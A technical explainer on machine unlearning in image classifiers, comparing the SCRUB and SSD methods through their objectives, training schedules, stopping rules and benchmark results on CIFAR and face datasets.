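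Suppose the teacher gives three classes the probabilities (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and the student gives them (0.1, 0.45, 0.45). The first class contributes 0.9 × log 9, or about 1.98, and each of the others contributes 0.05 × log(1/9), or about −0.11, so the divergence is about 1.76. If the student's probability for the first class drops to 0.001 and the other two share the rest equally, the divergence rises to about 5.9. Each further tenfold drop in that probability adds about 2.1, so the divergence has no upper limit.

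The gradient of the divergence with respect to the student's score for class $k$ is $q_k - p_k$, and training increases the divergence by moving each score in the direction of its gradient. If the teacher gives the first class a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.1, the gradient for the first score is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. When the student's probability falls to 0.001, the gradient is −0.899. The gradient doesn't shrink in size as the student moves away from the teacher, so nothing in the divergence itself stops training.

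The opposite problem occurs at the start, when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so every $q_k - p_k$ is zero and there is no push. *f-FUM* (Karimian, Bagheri and colleagues, 2026) adapts SCRUB to training data that stays on many separate devices, and explains that its version starts forgetting because the teacher runs in evaluation mode and the student in training mode. Batch normalisation, for example, rescales a layer's values using stored averages in evaluation mode and the current batch's averages in training mode, so the outputs differ slightly even though the weights are the same. ResNet-18 also contains batch normalisation, so a similar mismatch probably starts the forgetting in SCRUB.

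The divergence measures how much the student differs from the teacher, so it can also grow without the student becoming less accurate. In the example, a student with the probabilities (0.998, 0.001, 0.001) has a divergence of about 0.3 because it is *more* confident than the teacher in the first class. This matters little on the forget set, because a trained network usually gives the correct class of a training image a probability close to 1, which leaves almost no room for an increase.

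### The three-part objective

Write $d(x)$ for the divergence between teacher and student on image $x$, and $L(x,y)$ for the student's cross-entropy loss. SCRUB looks for the student that minimises

$$\frac{c_{\text{dist}}}{N_{\text{retain}}}\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{retain}} d(x)\;+\;\frac{c_{\text{ce}}}{N_{\text{retain}}}\sum_{(x,y)\,\in\,\text{retain}} L(x,y)\;-\;\frac{1}{N_{\text{forget}}}\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{forget}} d(x)$$

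The first term rewards the student for agreeing with the teacher on the retain set, and the second rewards it for predicting the correct labels there. The third term has a minus sign, so minimising the whole expression pushes the student to disagree with the teacher on the forget set. The distillation weight $c_{\text{dist}}$ and the cross-entropy weight $c_{\text{ce}}$ balance the three terms. (Kurmanji and colleagues write them as α and γ, but α already stands for SSD's selection threshold.) The forget term uses no labels, so SCRUB needs them only for the retain set.

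The two retain terms overlap a good deal. Apart from a constant, the divergence from the teacher is a cross-entropy loss with the teacher's probabilities in place of the true label. When the teacher gives the correct class a probability near 1, as it does for most training images, both terms push the student toward nearly the same output. They differ on images where the teacher spreads its probability across several classes or favors the wrong one.

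For the same reason, the forget term is close to ordinary training in reverse. When the teacher is fully confident and correct, $d(x)$ equals $-\log q_y$, the student's usual loss, and SCRUB increases it. Kurmanji and colleagues also test a simpler method based on this idea, NegGrad+, which trains on a weighted loss that subtracts the forget set's cross-entropy from the retain set's. In their full-size experiments, they gave the retain set a weight of 0.9999 and the forget set 0.0001, and they warn that training quickly diverges when the retain set's weight is too small. SCRUB gives the forget term a weight of 1 and limits its effect through the number of updates instead.

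### Why SCRUB alternates between the two sets

In principle, training could minimise all three terms together. Kurmanji and colleagues found that the loss then oscillated, because the student was moving towards the teacher on some images and away from it on others, and the two movements interfered. They borrowed a remedy from generative adversarial networks, which pit two networks against each other and often train one for several steps before updating the other. SCRUB's schedule is:

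1. Run a max-step, which is one pass over the forget set that increases the divergence.
2. Run a min-step, which is one pass over the retain set that reduces the two retain terms.
3. Repeat both for a set number of rounds.
4. Finish with extra min-steps to repair any remaining damage to the retained classes.

When Kurmanji and colleagues removed one class from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the student made about 16 updates away from the teacher and about 845 towards it. They used two max-steps with batches of 512 images and three min-steps with batches of 128. They had set aside 10,000 of the 50,000 training images for validation, which left 4,000 images in the forget set and 36,000 in the retain set. Each max-step over the forget set therefore took 8 updates, and each min-step over the retain set took about 282.

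Sixteen updates can have a lasting effect because updates differ in size. At first the student matches the teacher on the retained images and fits their labels, so the min-step gradients are small until a max-step disturbs that fit. The max-step gradients grow as the student moves away from the teacher.

Kurmanji and colleagues chose different batch sizes for the forget and retain sets to control how many updates go in each direction. A forget-set batch of 128 would have quadrupled the 16 updates away from the teacher. To forget 100 images from one class, they used batches of 16 for the forget set and 64 for the retain set, with five steps of each kind, which comes to 35 updates away from the teacher and about 3,100 towards it. This was more updates in both directions than in the earlier case, for a fortieth as many images. The learning rate starts at 0.0005 and later drops to a tenth of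 that, which they describe as crucial for controlling the oscillation.

### What happens without each part

Kurmanji and colleagues tested the schedule by removing parts of it. They used two small datasets, one with five CIFAR-10 classes and one with the faces of five celebrities, each with 100 training images per class. The forget set was 25 images of one class.

Max-steps alone lowered accuracy on the forget set, but also on the retained and validation images. Karimian and colleagues illustrate the same failure with two well-separated classes of points on a plane, to which they added a few wrongly labelled points near the boundary as the forget set. Maximising the divergence on those points alone moved the boundary so far that the network misclassified clean points as well. Recovering from this amounted to retraining, whereas alternating the two kinds of step caused only a small, temporary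 distortion.

With too few max-steps, the student began to recognise the forgotten images again. The choice of forget set probably made this worse, because the other 75 images of the class stayed in the retain set and every min-step trained the student on them. When the forget set is a whole class, no such images remain, so this relearning should be weaker, though these experiments don't show by how much.

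Without the final min-steps, a longer run that alternated equally between max-steps and min-steps never reached a good balance. This result is hard to reconcile with the published settings. The pseudocode runs a min-step in every round, which implies that the listed min-steps are totals. But six of the twelve settings list equal numbers of max-steps and min-steps, so those runs would have had no extra min-steps at the end. One of them is the ResNet on the five-class CIFAR dataset, where the ablation found the extra steps necessary. If the listed min-steps instead come on top of the alternating ones, the CIFAR-10 run described above had five min-steps and about 1,410 updates towards the teacher.

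The cross-entropy term made the least difference. Including it slightly but consistently protected accuracy on the other images, and sometimes raised the student's accuracy on the forget set. A small effect is unsurprising because the term overlaps so much with distillation.

### When to stop, and rewinding

The divergence has no maximum, so someone has to decide when the student has forgotten enough. Kurmanji and colleagues stop when forget accuracy has dropped without a loss of retain accuracy, which took a few passes in their experiments. This rule is workable for a whole class, where the target forget accuracy is 0%, but often not for a subclass or part of a class. The 2023 survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* identifies the stopping point as the difficult question in using SCRUB for privacy, because the basic procedure maximises error on the forget set rather than aiming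 for the error of a retrained model.

Rewinding is the answer that Kurmanji and colleagues propose, and they call the combined method SCRUB+R. It estimates the right forget accuracy without retraining:

1. Collect held-out images with the same mix of classes as the forget set. If the forget set contains only dogs, the held-out images are all dogs.
2. Run SCRUB as usual and save the student after every epoch.
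3. Measure the final student's accuracy on the held-out images. This is the reference.
4. Go back to the saved student whose accuracy on the forget set is closest to the reference.

Suppose the forget set is 100 of the dog images, and the saved students classify 98%, 71% and 30% of them correctly. If the last student classifies 70% of the held-out dogs correctly, rewinding selects the second student, because 71% is closest to 70%. The last student's much lower accuracy on the forget set than on unseen dogs would be a sign that those images had been treated differently. Rewinding makes membership attacks less successful in some such cases.

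The reference is based on the idea that the final student has forgotten the chosen images as thoroughly as it ever will, so its correct answers on held-out images must come from generalisation. This assumes that the max-steps affect only the chosen images. But held-out dogs look much like forgotten dogs, so a student pushed too far may fail on both. The reference would then be lower than a retrained model's accuracy, and rewinding would stop at too late a checkpoint.

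SCRUB can also forget too little. Kurmanji and colleagues tune it to avoid hurting the other classes, and they report that this sometimes leaves forget accuracy too high when training ends. Rewinding can't help then, because the earlier students have usually forgotten even less.

Rewinding also depends on held-out images of the forgotten class, which are easy to find in a benchmark. But if the class is one person's face and that person has asked for deletion, the model's owner would need to keep other photographs of them to know when to stop.

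Alon and Dar (2025), in *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?*, choose the stopping point differently. After every epoch, they compare the student's average loss on the forgotten images with its loss on validation images from the same classes, and add a penalty for any drop in overall validation accuracy. They keep the epoch with the best score. Both losses come from the same student, so the comparison doesn't depend on how far a later student went. However, they searched 100 combinations of learning rate and loss weights for each ResNet, and 100 short training runs can easily take more compute than one retraining.

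### Replacing the unlimited push

Another option is for SCRUB to maximise the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead of the KL divergence. It compares each set of probabilities with the average of the two, and it can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69. For the two students in the worked example, whose KL divergences were 1.76 and 5.9, it is 0.37 and 0.52. Its gradient, and so the push on the student, fades by itself as the student's probability for the first class approaches zero.

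*f-SCRUB* generalises SCRUB to a family of divergences that includes both. Karimian and colleagues do the same in their version for separate devices, and argue that a bounded divergence reduces the risk of raising the loss on the deleted images too far when the right level is unknown. In their experiments, with the number of training rounds held equal, changing the divergence improved the trade-off between forgetting and accuracy in some settings and gave mixed results in others.

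A method that Kurmanji and colleagues call Bad-T avoids the problem by giving the student a target to move *towards*. As *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) describes it, the student learns to match a competent teacher's outputs on the retain set and an incompetent teacher's outputs on the forget set. The incompetent teacher is typically a network with random weights. *RULER* (2026) uses a simpler version with only the random teacher, and preserves performance on the retain set by training on its true labels.

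In the three-class example, a random teacher might give each class a probability of about one third. The student's divergence from that teacher starts at 0.93 and falls to zero as their outputs come to match, at which point the gradient vanishes. SCRUB's divergence instead starts at zero and can rise without limit. Imitating a random teacher therefore has a natural stopping point, though not necessarily the right one, because a retrained model doesn't usually predict at random and may, for example, classify a dog as a cat with high confidence.

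SCRUB doesn't aim to match the retrained model's answers either, but it does tend to produce confident ones. If the student's probabilities have reached (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), the forget term pushes its three scores by −0.8, +0.55 and +0.25. The wrong class that is already ahead gets the larger upward push, so its lead grows. Nothing in the forget term makes the winning class plausible, so the model could still classify a Boeing as a mushroom, the problem that Foster and colleagues describe.

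Kurmanji and colleagues report that Bad-T forgot less than SCRUB and did more damage to the rest of the network. They wrote their own version of Bad-T because no public code existed, and they trained it on the whole retain set because the 30% that its inventors used gave high test errors.

### What SCRUB takes for granted

An owner who uses SCRUB has to keep the retain set and its labels, because every min-step is a full pass over them. With SSD, the owner can store the importance scores and delete the images.

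The retain set must also be free of whatever the owner wants the network to forget. CIFAR-100 has separate classes for boys and girls under the broader label "people". If someone submits pictures of boys and girls but wants the network to forget people in general, the pictures of men, women and babies stay in the retain set, and SCRUB's min-steps keep training the network to recognise them. Zhu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupling the Class Label and the Target Concept in Machine Unlearning*, tried requests like this with two simpler methods, reversed training on the forget set and ordinary training on the retain set. Both came close to the retrained model when the request matched the network's labels, but they left much of the target intact when it was broader than the submitted classes. When the network had been trained only with the label "people" and had to forget just boys and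 girls, the forgetting also affected men, women and babies, because the network represented them all in much the same way.

SCRUB also assumes that the teacher's outputs on the retain set are worth copying. If some retained images have wrong labels and the teacher has learned them, both retain terms will preserve the mistake. The forget set also shaped the teacher's outputs on every image, including the retained ones. Suppose the class to be forgotten is dogs, and the teacher gives a picture of a cat an 85% chance of being a cat and a 10% chance of being a dog. A model retrained without dogs would give "dog" a probability near zero, but the distillation term trains the student to reproduce the 10%, which passes on some of what the teacher learned about how dogs look.

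The cross-entropy term works against this. For a single image, the two retain terms together are lowest when the student's output is a weighted average of the teacher's output and the true label:

$$q_k=\frac{c_{\text{dist}}\,p_k+c_{\text{ce}}\,y_k}{c_{\text{dist}}+c_{\text{ce}}}$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With equal weights, the student would give the cat picture a 5% chance of being a dog. Most training images leave less room for such leakage, because the teacher is nearly certain about them.

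The network also needs enough spare capacity to change its predictions for the forgotten images while keeping them elsewhere. Alon and Dar tested SCRUB and four other methods on networks of many widths, from very narrow to the standard size. Forgetting usually worked better in networks large enough to fit almost every training image. To see why, they took 300 planes through the space of possible images, each containing one forgotten image and two retained ones, and compared the network's predictions before and after unlearning at 2,500 points on each plane. The larger networks tended to change more predictions close to the forgotten images and fewer further away. The forget sets in these experiments were parts of classes, such as 200 images from two CIFAR-10 classes. Forgetting a whole class means changing predictions over a much larger region, so larger networks may not have the same advantage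 there.

SCRUB's most important assumption is that pushing outputs apart removes knowledge rather than just hiding it. Its objective depends only on the network's final probabilities, so the student could satisfy the forget term by lowering one score in the last layer while the earlier layers still detected fur, ears and snouts. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) includes an extreme case in small networks trained on handwritten digits. Deleting the output for one digit reduced accuracy on that digit to zero, but in a relearning test the altered network scored 97.5%, the same as the original, while retrained networks averaged 95.3%. SCRUB can also change the earlier layers, but its min-steps discourage large changes there because the retained classes use many of the same features.

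## What the inventors of each method reported

Neither of the 2023 papers that introduced SSD and SCRUB includes tests of the other method. Each reports that its own method can reduce accuracy on a whole class to 0% and usually lowers accuracy on the other classes by no more than about three percentage points.

### SSD on objects and faces

Foster and colleagues removed five classes from CIFAR-100, five from CIFAR-20 and five people from a set of 17,534 celebrity photographs, one at a time. The table gives their results for rockets and for the CIFAR-20 class "vehicles 2", and their average results for the five people.

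| Class removed | Network | Retain accuracy before | After SSD | Retrained | Forget accuracy before | After SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket (CIFAR-100) | ResNet-18 | 76.27% | 74.54% | 72.83% | 80.90% | 0% |
| Rocket (CIFAR-100) | Vision Transformer | 88.88% | 88.90% | 90.07% | 94.70% | 0% |
| Vehicles 2 (CIFAR-20) | ResNet-18 | 82.69% | 82.97% | 82.11% | 80.41% | 0% |
| Vehicles 2 (CIFAR-20) | Vision Transformer | 95.73% | 93.12% | 94.85% | 95.22% | 0% |
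| One person (faces) | ResNet-18 | 98.52% | 98.42% | 100.00% | 97.84% | 0% |

Retain accuracy can rise when a network forgets a class, because it can no longer mistake other images for that class. A picture of a bus that ResNet-18 used to label "vehicles 2" may now get its correct label. This probably explains the small gain in the third row. The Vision Transformer lost 2.6 points on the same task, a worse result than three of the four rival methods had.

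After SSD made ResNet-18 forget the rocket class, the network's accuracy on the retained classes was 1.7 points higher than the retrained model's. This is only weak evidence for SSD. The retrained ResNet-18s scored between 72.8% and 73.1% whichever of the five CIFAR-100 classes was removed, about 3.4 points below the original network. Removing 1% of the training images is unlikely to lower accuracy that much. More likely, the original training run differed from the retraining runs in some other way. The original network is therefore the better reference here, and SSD's accuracy was 1.7 points below it.

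The original face results may describe photographs that the network had trained on. The retrained network's score of exactly 100% is surprisingly high for held-out photographs of 104 people. In *SUPREME*, Andreou, Lanyon and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on the same dataset. One rival method beat their retrained ResNet-18s by 2.6 points on held-out photographs, so the retrained networks can't have averaged more than 97.4%.

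For the main comparison, Foster and colleagues chose methods that do some further training:

- Fine-tuning trains the original network on the retain set for five more epochs.
- Bad-T is the method with an incompetent teacher.
- Amnesiac unlearning gives the forgotten images random wrong labels and trains on those.
- UNSIR damages the class with noise designed to maximise the network's error, then repairs the other classes.

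When ResNet-18 was made to forget the rocket class, SSD and Bad-T tied, with 0% forget accuracy and 74.5% retain accuracy. Amnesiac unlearning also reached 0% forget accuracy, with 73.3% retain accuracy. With UNSIR, the network still recognised 28.7% of rockets. SSD compared better with its rivals on the Vision Transformer, where forget accuracy was 4.2% with Bad-T and 65.3% with UNSIR, and every rival had lower retain accuracy than SSD. Foster and colleagues claim only that SSD is competitive with these methods, and their results support that, even though SSD makes a single edit instead of training for several rounds.

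SSD's inventors also compared it with Fisher Forgetting, an older method that also does no further training. It uses similar importance scores but adds random noise to the weights instead of shrinking a selected few. After it removed rockets from ResNet-18, accuracy on the 99 remaining classes was 1.18%, close to the 1% expected from guessing, so the network had lost nearly all its ability to recognize the classes it was meant to keep. Fisher Forgetting also took about eight hours, while retraining took half an hour.

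### SCRUB on objects and faces

Kurmanji and colleagues removed one whole class from each of three datasets: CIFAR-10, Lacuna-10 (photographs of ten celebrities) and CIFAR-100. In CIFAR-10 they removed class 5, which is dogs in the standard numbering. They ran the first two datasets on ResNet-18 and on a simpler convolutional network called All-CNN. For CIFAR-100 they used VGG16, an older and much larger convolutional network with almost 138 million weights. The table converts their error rates to accuracies.

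| Dataset | Network | Test accuracy before | After SCRUB | Retrained | Retain accuracy after SCRUB (training images) | Forget accuracy after SCRUB (training images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 83.44% | 84.27% | 85.28% | 99.49% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | All-CNN | 84.44% | 84.94% | 86.03% | 99.88% | 0% |
| Lacuna-10 | ResNet-18 | 96.93% | 96.31% | 97.13% | 99.72% | 0% |
| Lacuna-10 | All-CNN | 98.44% | 98.00% | 98.41% | 100% | 0% |
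| CIFAR-100 | VGG16 | 64.16% | 61.73% | 63.08% | 99.22% | 0% |

For CIFAR-10, the test images apparently exclude the forgotten class, since retraining the network without dogs raised its test accuracy by 1.8 points. The retrained network gets every dog wrong, so including dogs would have lowered its accuracy by several points. The rise presumably occurred because the network no longer confuses cats with dogs. SCRUB's test column is therefore closer than its retain column to what Foster and colleagues call retain accuracy.

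After SCRUB, the CIFAR-10 network had a retain accuracy of 99.49%, so it misclassified about 180 of 36,000 training images, all of which the original network had classified correctly. Test accuracy is a better measure of damage, because a network can memorise its training images. SCRUB's test accuracy was 0.8 points above that of the original ResNet-18 and 1.0 point below that of the retrained one. In a second set of runs in the same paper, SCRUB reached 84.67% and retraining reached 85.31%, so the gap to retraining is small but appears in both sets.

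The CIFAR-100 result is less certain. SCRUB's test accuracy was 1.35 points below that of retraining, but it had a standard deviation of about three points over three runs. The competing methods did much worse. After NegGrad+, the method based on reversed training, VGG16 still classified half of the forgotten images correctly, and its test accuracy fell to 56.8%. After Bad-T, it still classified between 15% and 36% of them correctly, depending on how long Bad-T trained.

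In some tests on the smaller datasets, other methods matched SCRUB's 0% forget accuracy with similar test accuracy, and SCRUB's advantage was mostly speed. On CIFAR-10 with All-CNN, one of these was EU-k, which keeps the early layers and retrains only the last block, starting from its pretrained weights. Its test accuracy was 84.70%, 0.24 points below SCRUB's. On Lacuna-10 with ResNet-18, Fisher Forgetting also reached 0% forget accuracy and had slightly higher test accuracy than SCRUB, at 96.67%. But EU-k was only about 1.3 times as fast as retraining, and Fisher Forgetting was more than ten times slower than retraining.

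### How much faster than retraining?

Foster and colleagues report that making ResNet-18 forget the rocket class took 120 seconds with SSD and 1,805 seconds with retraining, so SSD was about 15 times as fast. Each total includes roughly 111 seconds of overhead for loading and scoring. Without it, SSD took 9 seconds and retraining about 1,694, a difference of roughly 190 times. Storing the importance scores in advance saves about 84% of SSD's own time, so a request would take a second or two, less than a thousandth of the time retraining takes.

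The 9-second figure is approximate because each total varied by about five seconds between runs, but the other four CIFAR-100 classes give 8 to 10 seconds. The figure applies only to the original, batched code.

The speedup also depends on how long the retraining takes. Foster and colleagues removed the same 500 rocket images from CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-20. Retraining ResNet-18 took 1,805 seconds with the CIFAR-100 labels and 453 with the CIFAR-20 labels. SSD's time hardly changed, so its speedup without the overhead fell from about 190 times to about 45. For the Vision Transformer on CIFAR-100, this speedup was only about 8 times.

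Kurmanji and colleagues report speed relative to retraining, as ratios rather than in seconds. On CIFAR-10, SCRUB was 7.84 times as fast as retraining for ResNet-18 and 6.36 times as fast for All-CNN. On Lacuna-10, the ratios were only 2.17 and 2.81. These ratios can't be corrected for loading and scoring time, as SSD's can, because the paper doesn't list that time separately.

SCRUB's speedup of 7.84 over retraining can't be fairly compared with SSD's 15 or 190, because the two groups used different implementations, datasets and graphics cards. These differences changed the apparent speed of Bad-T, which both papers timed, by a factor of ten. Kurmanji and colleagues found it 19 times as fast as retraining. In the SSD experiments, it took about the same time as SSD, which makes it roughly 190 times as fast as retraining once the overhead is excluded.

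These times exclude the search for good settings, for which Foster and colleagues ran 50 automated trials. At 120 seconds each, these would take 6,000 seconds, longer than three retrainings. An owner could avoid reloading the network for every trial, but would still have to score each result. The search saves time only if its settings work for many later requests.

### Why the results can't be ranked against each other

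Three unlearning methods besides retraining appear in both papers, but their results differ too much between the papers to be used for comparing SSD with SCRUB. Accuracy on the kept classes, given below, was measured on held-out images. Accuracy on the forgotten class was measured on training images in the SCRUB experiment and apparently on held-out images in the SSD experiment.

| Method, on ResNet-18 | SSD paper, CIFAR-100 rocket: kept classes | Forgotten class | SCRUB paper, CIFAR-10 class 5: kept classes | Forgotten class |
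|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.3% | 80.9% | 83.4% | 100% |
| Retraining | 72.8% | 0% | 85.3% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning | 64.1% | 0% | 83.6% | 100% |
| Fisher Forgetting | 1.2% | 0% | 73.6% | 0% |
| Bad-T | 74.5% | 0% | 80.4% | 5.3% |

Fine-tuning is the most striking case because it is so simple. The network just trains a little longer without the forgotten class. Foster and colleagues found that this erased the class completely and lowered accuracy on the others by 12 points. Kurmanji and colleagues found that it erased nothing and did no damage, even though they trained for ten epochs instead of five. The learning rate is a likely reason for the difference, since large steps can disrupt everything a network has learned, while small ones may barely change a network that already fits the retained images. Reading only one of these papers would give the wrong idea of how fine-tuning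 behaves in general.

The networks also differed in their pretraining. Kurmanji and colleagues pretrained their CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-100 for 30 epochs, and their face networks on 100 other celebrities. Foster and colleagues describe no such pretraining for ResNet-18. An unlearning method doesn't have to remove the general features a network learns in pretraining, and these features may make it easier to preserve accuracy on the remaining classes.

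Kurmanji and colleagues also trained without data augmentation, the usual practice of randomly cropping, flipping or rotating the training images so that a network can't simply memorise them. They acknowledge that their networks overfitted more than a modern CIFAR network would. The SSD networks were probably trained with augmentation, because Andreou and colleagues use it for ResNet-18 and aimed to match the original SSD code numerically. Images that a network has memorised may be easier or harder to forget than images it can recognise without having memorised them.

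Kurmanji and colleagues tuned SCRUB separately for each combination of network, dataset and task, aiming for the highest forget error that left the retain and validation errors intact. Foster and colleagues tuned SSD to match the retrained model's membership score, which doesn't require the most complete forgetting. They searched for settings on only two classes and then reused them, with some changes between networks and datasets, so SSD had fewer chances than SCRUB to fit each task.

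Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) say in *Parameter-tuning-free data entry error unlearning with adaptive selective synaptic dampening*, a follow-up to the SSD paper, that both SSD and SCRUB can lose a lot of performance without an extensive search for the right settings on each task. Using the same settings for both wouldn't solve this, because the two methods have different kinds of settings. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) tested nine unlearning methods on language models that also process images, which are more complex than image classifiers, and concluded that a fair comparison requires a separate search for each method.

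Both groups removed single classes from CIFAR-100, which is the closest their results come to a direct comparison. SSD lowered ResNet-18's held-out accuracy by 0.3 to 2.7 points for four of the five classes tested, and by far more for the fifth, "baby". SCRUB lowered VGG16's by 2.4 points for the one class tested. These results give no reason to prefer either method, because SCRUB's drop falls within SSD's range for those four classes, the two networks' starting accuracies were 12 points apart, and no class is known to appear in both experiments.

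### What an inventor's benchmark can establish

The two papers establish that both methods can work. SSD's results show that shrinking a small share of the weights can remove a class without ruining the network, whereas Fisher Forgetting ruined it on CIFAR-100. SCRUB's results show that pushing a network away from its own answers need not destroy its other knowledge, at least when someone has tuned the schedule.

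These experiments include few independent cases, which makes it hard to tell how often the methods work. The SCRUB experiments on forgetting a whole class used one class from each of three datasets. Testing more classes would be more informative than repeating the same one, because a class is harder to separate when others resemble it. SSD was tested on more classes, but its best-known results are for rockets and vehicles 2, the two classes Foster and colleagues used to choose its settings. Mushrooms are a fairer test because they weren't used for that purpose. When the class to forget was mushrooms, SSD reduced ResNet-18's forget accuracy from 80.1% to 0% and its retain accuracy from 76.3% to 75.6%, so its success on rockets wasn't only due to tuning.

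Inventors also know their own method best and have the most reason to spend time on it. Even without bad faith, a method may look weaker than it is when rivals implement and tune it, as Kurmanji and colleagues did with Bad-T. Foster and colleagues themselves say that the lack of standard evaluations makes it unclear which method is best.

SSD's inventors reported a spread of zero for its CIFAR results because they applied it repeatedly to the same trained network and got the same result each time. The zero spread therefore doesn't show how SSD would perform on another network trained in the same way. Andreou and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18s on the face dataset and removed five people from each. SSD's held-out retain accuracy averaged 9.1 points below retraining, with a standard deviation of 7.4 points, compared with a gap of 1.6 points in the original face experiment. SSD came closer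 to retraining on the Vision Transformer, with an average gap of 2.4 points and a standard deviation of 1.0.

The accuracy measurements and membership attacks in both papers use only a network's outputs. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) proposes larger tests that also compare the internal representations of unlearned and retrained networks.

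## Independent tests of the two methods on the same networks

When one group runs SSD and SCRUB on the same trained network, both methods start from identical weights and use the same images. This avoids most of the problems with comparing results reported separately by the methods' inventors. Safa and colleagues made such a comparison in December 2024, and Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang made another in *Learning with Unlearning* (November 2026). Two other papers from late 2026 report tests of SSD or its loss-free version without SCRUB. Their results can't be used to rank the two methods, but they help explain why SSD succeeds in one test and fails in another.

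### Forgetting rockets

Safa and colleagues made a ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer forget the rocket class of CIFAR-100. On ResNet-18, both methods reduced accuracy on that class to 0%. On the other 99 classes, SCRUB's accuracy was 100.02% of the original network's, SSD's was 99.63% and the retrained model's was 95.04%. SSD took 214 units of time (probably seconds, though the paper doesn't say), SCRUB 528 and retraining 5,840. SSD was about 2.5 times as fast as SCRUB and 27 times as fast as retraining.

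SCRUB also scores higher than SSD on accuracy over the whole test set, with 98.97% against 98.61%. Both figures are about a point lower than the retain accuracies because rockets are one class in a hundred and the network now gets all of them wrong. The gap is close enough to one point to suggest that Safa and colleagues measured retain accuracy on held-out images too. SCRUB's lead over SSD is small. For a network that starts at 76%, like the ResNet-18 in the original SSD experiments, it would be about 0.3 percentage points, or 30 of the 9,900 test images from the kept classes.

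On the Vision Transformer, both methods again reached 0% forget accuracy. SCRUB again had the higher retain accuracy, at 102.91% of the original compared with 99.96% for SSD. SSD was faster by a wider margin than before, taking 2,264 seconds compared with 8,339 for SCRUB.

SCRUB's accuracy gain here is weaker evidence than it looks, because any method that trains the network further can improve its accuracy. Safa and colleagues say that the original Vision Transformer had not trained to saturation, and retraining it without rockets raised its accuracy to 105.52% of the original. A simple method that gives the forgotten images random wrong labels and trains for one epoch reached 108.27%. SSD does no training, so it could not benefit in this way. Extra training was especially effective with SCRUB's settings, because a distillation weight of 0.001 and a cross-entropy weight of 0.99 make its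 min-steps almost the same as ordinary training on the correct labels. SCRUB took two-thirds as long as retraining and produced a less accurate network, so retraining would have been the better choice.

Safa and colleagues do not describe a search for the best settings of either method. For SSD they used λ = 1, with α = 15 on ResNet-18 and α = 25 on the Vision Transformer. For SCRUB they used what they call the default settings but doubled the epochs from two to four. They tested only one class, rockets, and do not report how much the results varied between runs. Foster and colleagues had used rockets as one of two classes to choose SSD's original settings, so the choice of class may favour SSD.

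In another experiment, Safa and colleagues used both methods to make a ResNet-18 forget random images from CIFAR-10. SSD didn't change any of the accuracies, which they count as a failure to forget, but the retrained model's accuracy on those images was also within about 1% of the original's. SCRUB did much worse. When the forget set was 5% of the data, retain accuracy fell to 83% of the original model's, while accuracy on the forget set rose to 104% of the original's. This rise is the opposite of what SCRUB's objective rewards, so unsuitable settings or a mistake in the code seem more likely causes than a weakness of the method.

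### Other classes, subclasses and random images

Vahedifar and colleagues propose a method that sorts weights into four groups by how much each weight matters to the data to be kept and to the data to be deleted. They compared it with SSD, SCRUB and several other methods on ResNet-18 and a plain convolutional network, with three training seeds for each. They chose every method's settings on validation images and ruled out settings that lowered accuracy too far below the retrained model's.

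Neither SSD nor SCRUB was reliable in these tests. On CIFAR-10, SCRUB made both networks forget the chosen class completely, while SSD left forget accuracy at 74.6% on the plain network and at 92.7% on ResNet-18, down from 93.9%. On CIFAR-100, SSD did better on the plain network, lowering forget accuracy from 70.0% to 8.0%, while SCRUB lowered it only to 64.3%. Both methods only partly removed the class from ResNet-18, where forget accuracy fell from 72.3% to 35.0% with SSD and to 31.7% with SCRUB.

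SSD does not always fail on CIFAR-10. In *UnAct*, Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) tested SSD but not SCRUB, and SSD reduced forget accuracy to 0% on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the main results for forgetting a whole class. All accuracies are percentages of the original network's accuracy on held-out images, the scale that Safa and colleagues use. Some of the plain network's accuracies on kept classes are calculated from its overall test accuracy and its forget accuracy.

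| Test | SSD: kept classes | SSD: forgotten class | SCRUB: kept classes | SCRUB: forgotten class | Seconds: SSD / SCRUB / retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safa and colleagues, ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 99.6 | 0 | 100.0 | 0 | 214 / 528 / 5,840 |
| Safa and colleagues, Vision Transformer, CIFAR-100 | 100.0 | 0 | 102.9 | 0 | 2,264 / 8,339 / 12,451 |
| Vahedifar and colleagues, plain network, CIFAR-10 | 95.8 | 79.8 | 100.5 | 0 | 6.4 / 6.1 / 495 |
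| Vahedifar and colleagues, plain network, CIFAR-100 | 99.1 | 11.4 | 99.9 | 91.9 | 5.1 / 4.9 / 478 |
| Muizz and colleagues, ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 100.3 | 0 | not run | not run | |
| Muizz and colleagues, ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 99.9 | 0 | not run | not run | |

The size of the forget set may explain part of the reversal between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A CIFAR-10 class has ten times as many training images as a CIFAR-100 class. With the same batch size and number of passes, SCRUB's student makes a tenth as many updates away from the teacher on CIFAR-100, which may be too few. SSD has more trouble with the larger forget set on CIFAR-10, because a weight is less likely to pass a given threshold when the forget set is a larger share of the data.

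This can't be the whole explanation. Vahedifar and colleagues also tested both methods on recordings of 20 people controlling a virtual tool, divided into 100 classes. Forget accuracy after SCRUB was 0% on ResNet-18 but 52.5% on the plain network. After SSD, it was about 37% on both.

Both methods also had trouble forgetting subclasses. In the two CIFAR datasets, the retrained models still assigned the correct broad label to 23% to 27% of the forgotten subclass's images. After SCRUB, the share was between 73% and 91%. SSD came closer on average, with 51% to 84%, but its standard deviation was about 30 points in three of the four cases, which suggests that it removed much of the subclass from some networks and hardly affected others. SSD also did more damage on the plain CIFAR-10 network, where retain accuracy averaged 78.6%, compared with 94.6% for SCRUB.

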